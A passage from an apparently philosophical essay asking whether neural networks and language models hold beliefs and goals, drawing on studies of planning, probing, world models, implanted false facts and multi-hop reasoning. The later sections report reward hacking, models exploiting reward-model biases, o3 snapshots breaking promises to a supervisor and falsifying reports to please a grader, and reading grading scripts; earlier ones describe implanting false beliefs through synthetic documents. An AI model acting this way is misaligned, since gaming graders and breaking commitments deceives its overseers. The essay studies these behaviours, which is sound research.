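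An experiment by Bush and colleagues supports this reading. They gave the network levels that had no player, so nothing could push the boxes. The network still formed paths from the boxes to the targets, though it sometimes lost them later. Planning looks rather like a habit here, since boxes and targets are enough to trigger it. The network works out a new route each time, but always for the same purpose.

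Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a "mesa-optimizer", a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues think the activity in the path channels works partly like a value, because it favours some moves over others and spreads along a path from good and bad endings. This learned value differs from the training reward, which penalised every step, because the activity on a path does not fall as the path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the shorter path joins up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

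Research has shown that the network doesn't simply steer towards whatever was rewarded. The distinction between what is steered towards and what was rewarded also mattered for Elena and her trip to Japan. The network therefore has a goal in a stronger sense than the Q-learner does, but it still doesn't have a desire that could change while its beliefs stayed the same.

### A language model looking for a square

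A language model might meet the fourth requirement more easily, because it can receive its goal in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, so its error rates are no guide to those of the strongest models of 2026. The model received a grid written as text, with walls, its own position and a goal square, and after some written reasoning it chose one step at a time.

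The model took optimal steps 97.3 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It also did worse with more walls, making no errors on open grids but taking optimal steps only 66.6 per cent of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was evidently not relying on a preference for, say, the bottom right-hand corner.

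The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it could take a detour to reach a later goal. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its mistaken steps were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of attempts, slightly less often than the 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key.

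Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, the model resembles a rat acting partly from habit. When there was no door, it usually left the key alone, which a simple learned response of approaching keys would not explain, but it still sometimes went for the key when it had no reason to.

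They also tested what the model represented. A small neural network, trained as a probe on activations from just before the model began to reason, correctly identified what was on a given square about 70 per cent of the time. On grids where this probe was 75.7 per cent accurate, a linear probe was only 39.1 per cent accurate. The decoded map was blurred. It usually put the goal and the model's own position a square or two off, and it showed walls poorly. After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent.

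The next step, by contrast, became easier to predict. A second kind of probe predicted it correctly in 41.5 per cent of cases before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The probe's best result for predicting all of the first five steps was only 7.3 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing, and it came from the activations before the reasoning. The model seems to start with a rough representation of the grid and a vague route, and to end with little more than the next step.

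The most interesting result for a theory of belief is that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. If a person walks towards where they wrongly think the station is, we blame the belief and not the desire, and the researchers interpret many of the model's errors in this way. They may be right, but some of the agreement is probably luck, since there are only four possible steps and often more than one is optimal. The real grid also fitted the model's steps better overall than the decoded map did. This reversed once the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, which also makes more steps count as right.

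There is less evidence here than in Sokoban that the decoded states affect the model's choices. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, and then only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. So the map can be decoded from activations at places where the model doesn't use it.

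### A theorem about agents with many goals

Researchers have to repeat probes and interventions for each new network. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) gave a proof that applies to every sufficiently competent agent, however it came about. They showed that anyone who knows how such an agent would act for each of its possible goals can work out a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state.

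The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a button opens a gate 30 per cent of the time. A robot must commit with its first move to either "at most twice" or "more than twice", and it succeeds if the gate opens that many times in ten presses. A competent robot will choose "more than twice", which has a probability of about 62 per cent. If we change the number from two to three, it will choose "at most three times", which has a probability of about 65 per cent. We can infer from this switch that the gate opens about three times in ten, although we have seen only the robot's choices.

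The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change. The agent must have at least two actions and must take its goal as an input. Its goals can be sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the recovered estimate is then at most

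√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible (δ = 0), sequences of 51 sub-goals guarantee an error of at most 0.1. An agent that is only half as successful as it could be must handle sequences of 101 for the same guarantee. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

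Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain any such model. An agent needs one when its goals take several steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) considers agents that can't see the whole state.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any sufficiently capable agent contain information about what its actions lead to. They do not claim that the agent has beliefs about this, or prove that it uses a model to plan. The theorem would also apply to an enormous table, copied from a perfect planner, that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history, yet looking up an entry involves no reasoning about what actions lead to. A real network could hardly store such a table, for the reason Shea gave about ready-made responses, so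 a capable agent probably calculates its choices in a way that needs less storage, though the proof does not show this.

The theorem also assumes that an agent can accept a new goal and act on what it already knows about its environment. An agent that can do this comes close to meeting the fourth requirement by definition. The Sokoban network can't receive a goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the evidence that it plans has to come from its activations.

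### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A separate question is how much a network has to know about the world to predict it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. They used 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system, and the network's predictions for new systems were almost perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using the fact that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained orbits by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them, and he could apply the same law to other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether the network could only predict orbits, as Kepler did, or had learned something like Newton's law.

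The researchers reasoned that how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task shows what it has learned. They trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version of the test, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the network's predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made sense. One depended only on the mass of one body. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law each time.

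The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. They had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict the next move.

This result is consistent with the theorem. The orbit network had no goals and took no actions. It was very good at predicting what comes next, which is all that Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to have picked out the facts that explain the sequence and to be able to apply them to a new task. An agent could satisfy the theorem with knowledge like Kepler's, which predicts orbits without explaining them.

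Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data, so the result doesn't show that such networks can't learn about forces. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, and the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

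What their network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. When it was given the last 100, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it was given only the last two, which are enough to calculate the next position by Newton's laws, the probe could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, over calculating the force.

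Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes, which can find information that a network never uses, as the language model's map of the grid illustrates. To learn whether their two-position network could apply what it encodes about force to a new problem, as Newton could, researchers would need to give it a test like the one that the original network failed.

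## Whether a fact taught to a language model enters its reasoning

Researchers have tested language models in a similar way, by teaching a model a new fact and then giving it tasks in which the fact matters but isn't mentioned. False facts work well for this because the model is unlikely to have learned them already. A model gets most of its knowledge from its first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts.

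Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used fine-tuning to teach Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C). Another language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, set in an imaginary world where bakers normally used 450°F. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts, because without them Llama tended to bring up the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

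They then tested whether the false fact affected the model's responses to indirectly related tasks. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe the safety rules on temperature in a commercial bakery, and to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner, so a model that believed the false fact should give a higher estimate. The researchers repeated this with 23 other false facts, one at a time. The models generally answered as if what they had learned was true, except with the most absurd facts. Some effects were quite indirect, such as when a model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

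Varied training documents helped especially with distant inferences. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as a model trained on varied documents, but it used the fact much less in these inferences.

### Which facts took hold

The researchers also challenged the models, either by telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. The fine-tuned models usually held on to the false fact, and some tried to persuade the second model. Models that were instead given the false fact in their instructions also used it in distant inferences, but often gave it up when challenged.

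Finally, the researchers trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. This is weak evidence of belief, because the probe gave similar results for models that had only been given the fact in their instructions. The researchers also trained a stricter probe on a smaller model that had learned 20 false facts and 20 true ones, looking for any single direction in its activations that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths.

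| Kind of false fact | Example | When challenged | Did the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually held | Never |
| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Usually held | In 2 cases out of 5 |
| A plausible technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually held | Yes |
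| A contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way | Yes |

The probe could detect the false facts, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that difference. Training implanted a false answer more firmly when the model had already assigned it a higher probability, and this prior probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation on most tests.

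The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text containing the same law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as the mistake. A person might also calculate with a formula that they would reject if they examined it. But if someone did this regularly, we would hesitate to say what they believed about gravity.

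Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model treat false facts as its own knowledge without new training for each fact. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked place before each document. They then put an unfamiliar false fact in that place. The original model treated such a fact as its own knowledge in 9 per cent of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65 per cent after training with 100 facts and 86 per cent after training with 10,000. However, the model abandoned the fact more easily when challenged than a model trained on thousands of documents about that fact.

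They also counted how often a model's activations pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong" while it answered. The count was high for the original model when it read a false fact, but low for a model that had learned the fact from documents. This supports the view that the trained model isn't merely pretending to accept the fact. But training on documents about one false fact also left the model worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts.

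A belief can also affect what someone learns later, and implanted facts did less well on this test. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in many other ways, but not if their instructions during training present the exploit as acceptable. Jose and Stastny put the same message into training documents instead. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, but they still misbehaved broadly once they had learned to do it. Training on documents had predictable effects on later learning when it added a new association, but was unreliable when it had to override an old one.

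Implanted falsehoods also raise a difficulty for Dretske that the rat and the bird did not. He holds that a state's content comes from what it indicated during learning. But bakers used 350°F throughout the model's training, so none of its states ever indicated that they used 450°F. People get false beliefs from newspapers in a similar way. Dretske could answer that the ideas of cakes, ovens and temperatures each got their content from indication, and that the documents only combined them in a new way. This seems right, but it relies on the reusable parts that Evans required, which recruitment does not explain.

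### Combining two facts without writing anything down

A language model reads back what it writes, so written reasoning, or chain of thought, lets it find one fact, write it down and use it to find the next. For example, a model that takes several sentences to estimate a bakery's costs can write down the oven temperature before it works out the wear on the oven. Some of the inference may therefore happen in the text. To test whether facts also combine inside the network, researchers make the model answer without writing out its reasoning first.

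Researchers often test whether a model can reason with facts it has learned by asking two-hop questions, in which the answer to one question supplies the subject of another. For example, answering "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" requires knowing that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions without written reasoning. The older GPT-4 answered 9.7 and 3.9 per cent. With four hops, every model did little better than guessing.

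Gemini got its best scores when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Without them, it correctly answered 46 per cent of the two-hop questions and 18 per cent of the three-hop ones. The numbers let the network do more computation before it replies, although they contain no information about the answer.

A model might also answer correctly because it remembers the whole combination from its training. Greenblatt chose unlikely combinations to prevent this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic instead looked inside a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found activity that represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The middle step, Texas, therefore helped cause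 the original answer, as the decoded plan did in the Sokoban network. The model also had a shortcut that contributed to the answer while bypassing this step.

The models had learned all these facts in their first stage of training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested facts that models learned by fine-tuning. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and put the two facts in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included a question that required both facts, along with its answer, with and without written reasoning, so the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the training included only the separate facts. The test was whether the models could then name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

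The four models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could state each fact separately. They also did well on the combined question if they first wrote that Russ is married to Hay, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this in two ways. A network works through its layers in order, so it can't use the first fact to look up the second if it stores the first in a later layer than the second. They therefore trained the earlier layers on the first facts and the later layers on the second, but accuracy stayed at chance. Adding a training signal that rewarded the network for representing Hay partway through the question didn't help either.

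The models did sometimes answer at once if both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also sometimes succeeded when they had already learned one of the facts before the experiment. For example, the researchers taught Llama that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Llama answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly. It could state nearly all the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, so it combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it could state both.

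### A fact the model can state but not use

Later work explains much of this failure. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that the models can reason perfectly well, and that fine-tuning stores the new fact in the wrong form. Suppose a model learns that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. It can tell you so, but if you ask who is head of state of her country, it names the head of state of her old country. The layers that look up a head of state need the phrase "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" to produce activations like those the word "Japan" produces. Shi measured how far apart they were:

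distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h stands for the activations at the end of the phrase, and e for the original model's activations at "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". At the layer where Qwen2.5-7B finishes processing the phrase, the typical distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 afterwards. So the model had learned to output "Japan", but its later layers didn't treat the phrase as referring to Japan any more than before.

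Shi then added a term to the training that reduced this distance to 0.16. On 213 two-hop questions, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 30 to 71 per cent. The unmodified model had scored 54 per cent on the same chains with the facts it originally knew. Adding practice questions to the training, to teach the model to reason, had made no difference. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real things, Llama's accuracy rose from 17 to 49 per cent. It could answer 67 per cent when the question named the thing.

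Shi's evidence is strong, because replacing activations alone also restored much of the accuracy of a model that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning. But the middle step in each of these questions was something the model already knew about, such as Japan, so it is still unclear whether the same repair would work for Russ and Hay, where the model learned both facts by fine-tuning. A faulty middle step also can't explain every failure, since *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that later layers often fail to use a middle step that the network has found correctly.

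The fact about Hay resembles Stich's stored rule of grammar, which was isolated from the speaker's beliefs. But a speaker can't state the rule, whereas the model can state the fact and, once it has, reason from it. In this respect, the model is more like a man in Hess's experiment who can infer something from the size of the pupils only after someone has pointed them out, except that the model can do this without help by writing the fact down.

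A model that writes out its steps is still doing the reasoning itself. A man who multiplies 347 by 68 on paper is reasoning even if he couldn't do it in his head, since he reads each line and uses it to get the next. Similarly, the model has to read the name "Hay" and use it to find the city. But good written reasoning isn't evidence that the same facts are connected inside the network. A model that knows about Russ and Hay meets the third requirement, inference to new states, only when it can write.

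### Information that was no use at the time

In 2023, researchers reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that went from B to A, and called this the reversal curse. In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue that this is one case of a wider failure, in which neural networks mostly fail to learn and later use information that had no bearing on the task they were learning at the time. The rats that wandered through a maze without food did learn where things were, and used this later.

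One experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. A network learned both to recite the codebooks and to encode messages with them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a training message. The network could recite the replacements for these symbols. It could also use them to encode a message when the definition was in its input, but it almost always failed when the definition was absent.

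In another experiment, networks learned to find their way to objects in a set of mazes. Each maze contained 20 objects, but only 15 served as goals during training. The networks passed the other five many times on their way elsewhere, but were much worse at reaching one of these when the researchers made it the goal.

The researchers then gave the networks a kind of memory for particular episodes by putting the relevant earlier experience back into the input before each test, usually along with some irrelevant ones. This solved the problem for codebooks and reversed facts, and helped somewhat in the mazes. It depended on training examples that contained both a piece of information and a use for it, from which the network learned how to use such information. Without those examples, the network with the added memory solved only about 6 per cent of the codebook tests and 12 per cent of the reversals.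 The researchers also chose which experiences to retrieve, and a system that had to find them itself would presumably do worse.

These failures are roughly what we should expect if training only recruits internal states to produce particular outputs. The network stored each replacement because storing it helped with reciting, and the stored state then controlled little besides reciting. That fits Dretske's account of learning very well, but it also supports Ludwig's objection that recruiting a state for one output gives us no reason to think it explains another. Lampinen and colleagues allow that networks can sometimes generalise. For instance, a network that has learned that other birds have wings may extend this to eagles because it associates eagles with birds.

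Written reasoning can help a model retrieve facts, because a fact the model writes down becomes part of its input. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that such reasoning can reduce the reversal curse. Developers can also reduce it by changing how they train a model, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that the network then stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries. By contrast, someone who thinks that Plato taught Aristotle needs only that one thought to answer both "Who taught Aristotle?" and "Whom did Plato teach?"

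### Stating the right choice and making another

Recent models seldom fail to act on the right conclusion once they have reached it in writing. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play simulated poker and checked separately whether the stated decision followed from the reasoning and whether the model then acted on that decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision in 0.7 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4 per cent. An automatic reading of the models' free text had put the figure at 22 to 26 per cent, mostly because it misread their decisions. More errors occurred between the reasoning and the stated decision, as when Haiku misapplied the rules of the game.

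Earlier and smaller models were much worse at acting on what they had worked out. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma2 27B on a slot-machine problem, in which the model repeatedly chose one of several buttons with different average rewards. They told the model to use a standard method that scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. The bonus stops a player from settling too early on a button that happened to give high rewards at first.

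Gemma's written calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time, but it pressed that button in only 21 per cent of those cases. In 58 per cent of them (64 per cent according to the paper's introduction), it worked out that it should try something new but pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar gap in another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which acted on its correct calculations 41.6 per cent of the time.

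*STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for such a gap doesn't distinguish not knowing what to do from knowing but not doing it. Schmied and colleagues' test largely avoids this problem, because the model's own text contained the right answer. Gemma was rather like the rats that avoided the place where the sickening sugar arrived but kept pressing the lever for it. In both cases, the information affected one kind of output but had not yet affected another.

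Schmied and colleagues found that the gap shrank when they trained models by reinforcement on the models' own written reasoning. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared two versions of a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, on tasks that required an outside tool. In the ordinary version, cases in which the model knew it needed the tool but didn't use it were more common than the reverse by 42.58 percentage points. The difference was 1.96 points in the version that reasons in writing before it answers.

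A model can also fail to act on a conclusion it never wrote down. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in strategic games, a probe could read the estimate a model needed from the same layers that formed its action, although the model used the estimate poorly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested the effect of written reasoning more directly, in text versions of grid worlds. When the researchers moved the beginning of a model's reasoning from one decision into another and made the model act, its action followed the transplanted text. Editing the model's activations while it reasoned gave them much less control over its actions.

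## Whether a language model's beliefs and goals combine to produce new actions

A model that acts on a conclusion it has just written down may not have a goal. Better evidence of a goal would be an action that nobody had rewarded, and that the model takes because something it has learned bears on what it is already trying to do. Samuel Marks and colleagues found roughly this behaviour in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents describing biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training and sometimes give high scores for the wrong things. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that it had only read about.

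Suppose a model is trained on two documents. One says that a scorer gives extra marks to recipes containing chocolate, and the other says that it gives extra marks to poems that end with a comment on the poem. The model then practises only on recipes, and the scorer rewards it for using chocolate. If it later puts chocolate in a soup, the explanation is that rewards have strengthened a link between requests for recipes and chocolate, much as food strengthened the link between C and pressing. But if it also starts adding comments to its poems, rewards can't have strengthened a link between the two, because it has never been rewarded for a poem. It has only learned that the scorer favours such comments, which gives it a reason to add them only if it wants a high score.

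The poems illustrate Ludwig's objection that recruiting a state for one output can't explain a different output. They also resemble the case Dretske hoped for, in which states with separate histories act together, because the model learned about poems in one stage of training and learned to get high scores in another.

### A rule with a gap in it

The result may have a simpler explanation. The model had practised doing what scorers favoured according to the documents, and it may have learned this as a broad response pattern that spread to the remaining biases. A dog that has learned to sit for three people will usually sit for a fourth, and we needn't suppose it has worked out what the fourth person wants.

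The order of events can rule out the explanation that reading about a behaviour is enough to make a model copy it. If that were true, the model would exploit every bias before it had practised exploiting any. If it exploits the unpractised biases only after practising others, the practice must have taught it something general.

The model could have learned the rule "if scorers favour ___, do ___", with the blanks filled by anything it has read about scorers. This is much more than an indicator-response mapping, which would need separate links for chocolate and comments. It is also non-content-specific in Shea's sense, because it works the same way whatever fills the blanks. But the goal would be built into the rule, as the goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the weights of the Sokoban network. To show a belief-desire psychology, researchers would need to find that the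 same fact about the scorer leads to a different action when the model is trying to please someone else.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came close to running that test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, though for a practical reason. They wanted to detect "reward-seeking" models, which try to please the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's work) instead of doing what users or developers intend. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows those intentions, so the researchers looked for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about the grader.

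They taught these beliefs with synthetic documents, the method that gave Llama its false belief about baking cakes. If a model read about the grader in its instructions instead, it might recognise a test and do what it thought the tester wanted. The researchers also found that describing only the grader's preference was not enough, because a model might infer that users want the same thing. So they taught each copy of a model that the grader and OpenAI's leadership have opposite preferences. One copy was taught that the grader rewards single quotation marks around text in a computer program, while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones, and the other was taught the reverse. Python, the programming language in the test, accepts both, so the model has little other reason to prefer one.

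This also rules out the explanation that reading about a style merely makes a model more likely to use it. Both copies read about the same two styles and the same two parties, in equal amounts, so they would then write in the same way. A consistent difference between them means that they have learned which party wants which style. This is a small instance of the recombination that Evans required of thought, because the two sets of documents arrange the same parts differently. The documents also contain no examples of a model responding to what a party rewards or wants, so the copies have no such behaviour to imitate.

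Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a long period of reinforcement learning that was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Besides the grader and the leadership, they used the community of people who program with language models and, as a control, fictional European regulations about coding style. These four make six pairs. With three features of coding style and two directions for each pair, the researchers needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each snapshot.

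Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other three parties. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they were not just more responsive to anything they had read. The increase varied in size, and was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but doubtful for some pairs on the other two.

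### Breaking a promise to finish a task

The researchers then ran the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

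| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so for coding style Højmark and colleagues compared the logarithms of the odds:

gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when the grader rewards it, and p₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. For the promises, the gap is about 0.7 for the early snapshot and 4.2 for the late one. The documents in which the grader rewards finishing therefore made the odds of a broken promise about twice as high in the early snapshot and nearly 70 times as high in the late one.

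Before reading any documents, the late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. It changed its behaviour when it read that the grader rewards honesty. It seems to have kept trying to meet the grader's criteria but stopped breaking its promise, because breaking it would no longer meet them. This is a little like the experiments in which rats pressed a lever less once free pellets had made pressing pointless. But the rats learned about the change by experience, while the model had only read about the grader, and the fine-tuning gave it no reward for keeping or breaking promises.

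Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where a model could complete its task only by falsifying a report. They also print examples of the model's written reasoning, which they chose for clarity. In one, the late snapshot writes that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, and it raises the option of admitting that it can't do the task. It then writes that the grader runs tests on the code, that the tests would fail, and that it should therefore finish the task, and it goes on to make the promise and break it. This is reasoning from an end to a means, like Elena's reasoning from Japan to a plane ticket.

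The comparison between the snapshots fits awkwardly with Dretske's account of desire. Rewards from graders had shaped both snapshots, so if being receptive to a reward is enough for wanting it, both wanted high scores. Reward theories of desire that consider only what acts as a reward imply the same. Yet learning what the grader rewards had far more effect on the late snapshot. Further training seems to have changed how much the model's beliefs about the grader guided what it did. That is closer to a change in what the model was trying to bring about than to a change in what had reinforced it.

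### The same belief with a different goal

Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on models whose goals they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, so that one tried to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. The copies learned these goals by imitating examples, so the training would not have made them agents by Butlin's 2022 condition. They are still useful evidence because they show the effect of changing a model's goal while keeping its belief the same.

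On short programming tasks, documents with the same content led the copies to write in different styles, each using the style preferred by the party it had learned to please. For the copy that had learned to please the grader, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often it used one style by 81 percentage points. The copy that had learned to please users was less consistent. On the other three sets of tasks, it slightly favored the grader's preferences on average, perhaps because the original model already did.

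When the researchers changed only the belief, the action changed, and it usually changed when they changed only the goal. No indicator-response mapping from the documents to a coding style would produce this pattern, and the result comes close to meeting the fourth requirement. But the researchers had to train a separate copy for each goal, whereas the same Nora, with the same knowledge of her cupboards, gave up tea the day her doctor advised it.

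An earlier version of the experiment failed. The researchers had taught the copies about one party at a time, and a copy often adopted the style even when it was trying to please a different party. For example, the copy that pleased OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style. In its written reasoning, it concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and it used that style. Højmark and colleagues considered this a flaw in the measurement, but to a philosopher it is evidence of the third requirement, since the model reached a new conclusion about the leadership and then acted on it. The researchers add that the training may also have blurred together the model's ideas of different parties, which would be weaker evidence.

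They found further evidence in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass tests by editing the test files. Teaching gpt-oss-120b the grader's preference about one feature of coding style changed how often it followed that style by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the change rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents used to teach the preference never mentioned editing tests, so learning one way to get a high score had made the models more responsive to an unrelated fact about what gets a high score.

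A rule with a gap in it could still explain much of this. The documents about honesty described situations quite similar to the test, so the late snapshot did not have to invent a plan. But the rule would also have to cover other behaviour. Snapshots of o3 searched for and read the scripts that would grade them, in up to a third of attempts on some tests. Reading a script, choosing a quotation mark and breaking a promise have little in common except that each might raise the score. By Bennett's rule, that is a reason to credit the model with a goal. If the rule with a gap also lets the model choose among several means, having it may differ little from wanting to please the grader.

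Causal evidence also comes from inside a network. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that when it suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

The evidence from o3 is limited because the trend comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the model may not have applied what it had read. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times, and even then models often failed to recall the facts during more complex tasks.

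### Why varied training might favour seeking reward

A language model can earn high rewards without any idea of what a reward is. In the extreme case, it memorises the best action for every situation in its training. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training would instead favour reasoning about reward. It divides a network's attempts into those that use such reasoning and those that rely on skills specific to one kind of task. Each approach becomes more common when it works better than the other, and each improves with practice.

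Suppose there is enough computation for 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 if there are 1,000. A habit of asking what the grader will check can get practice from all 10,000 attempts either way. Greater variety therefore favours the general habit, provided it gives better results on average and skill in using it carries over between tasks at least as well as the special tricks do. In the simplified model, a habit that is rarer at the start needs more variety to beat the special tricks.

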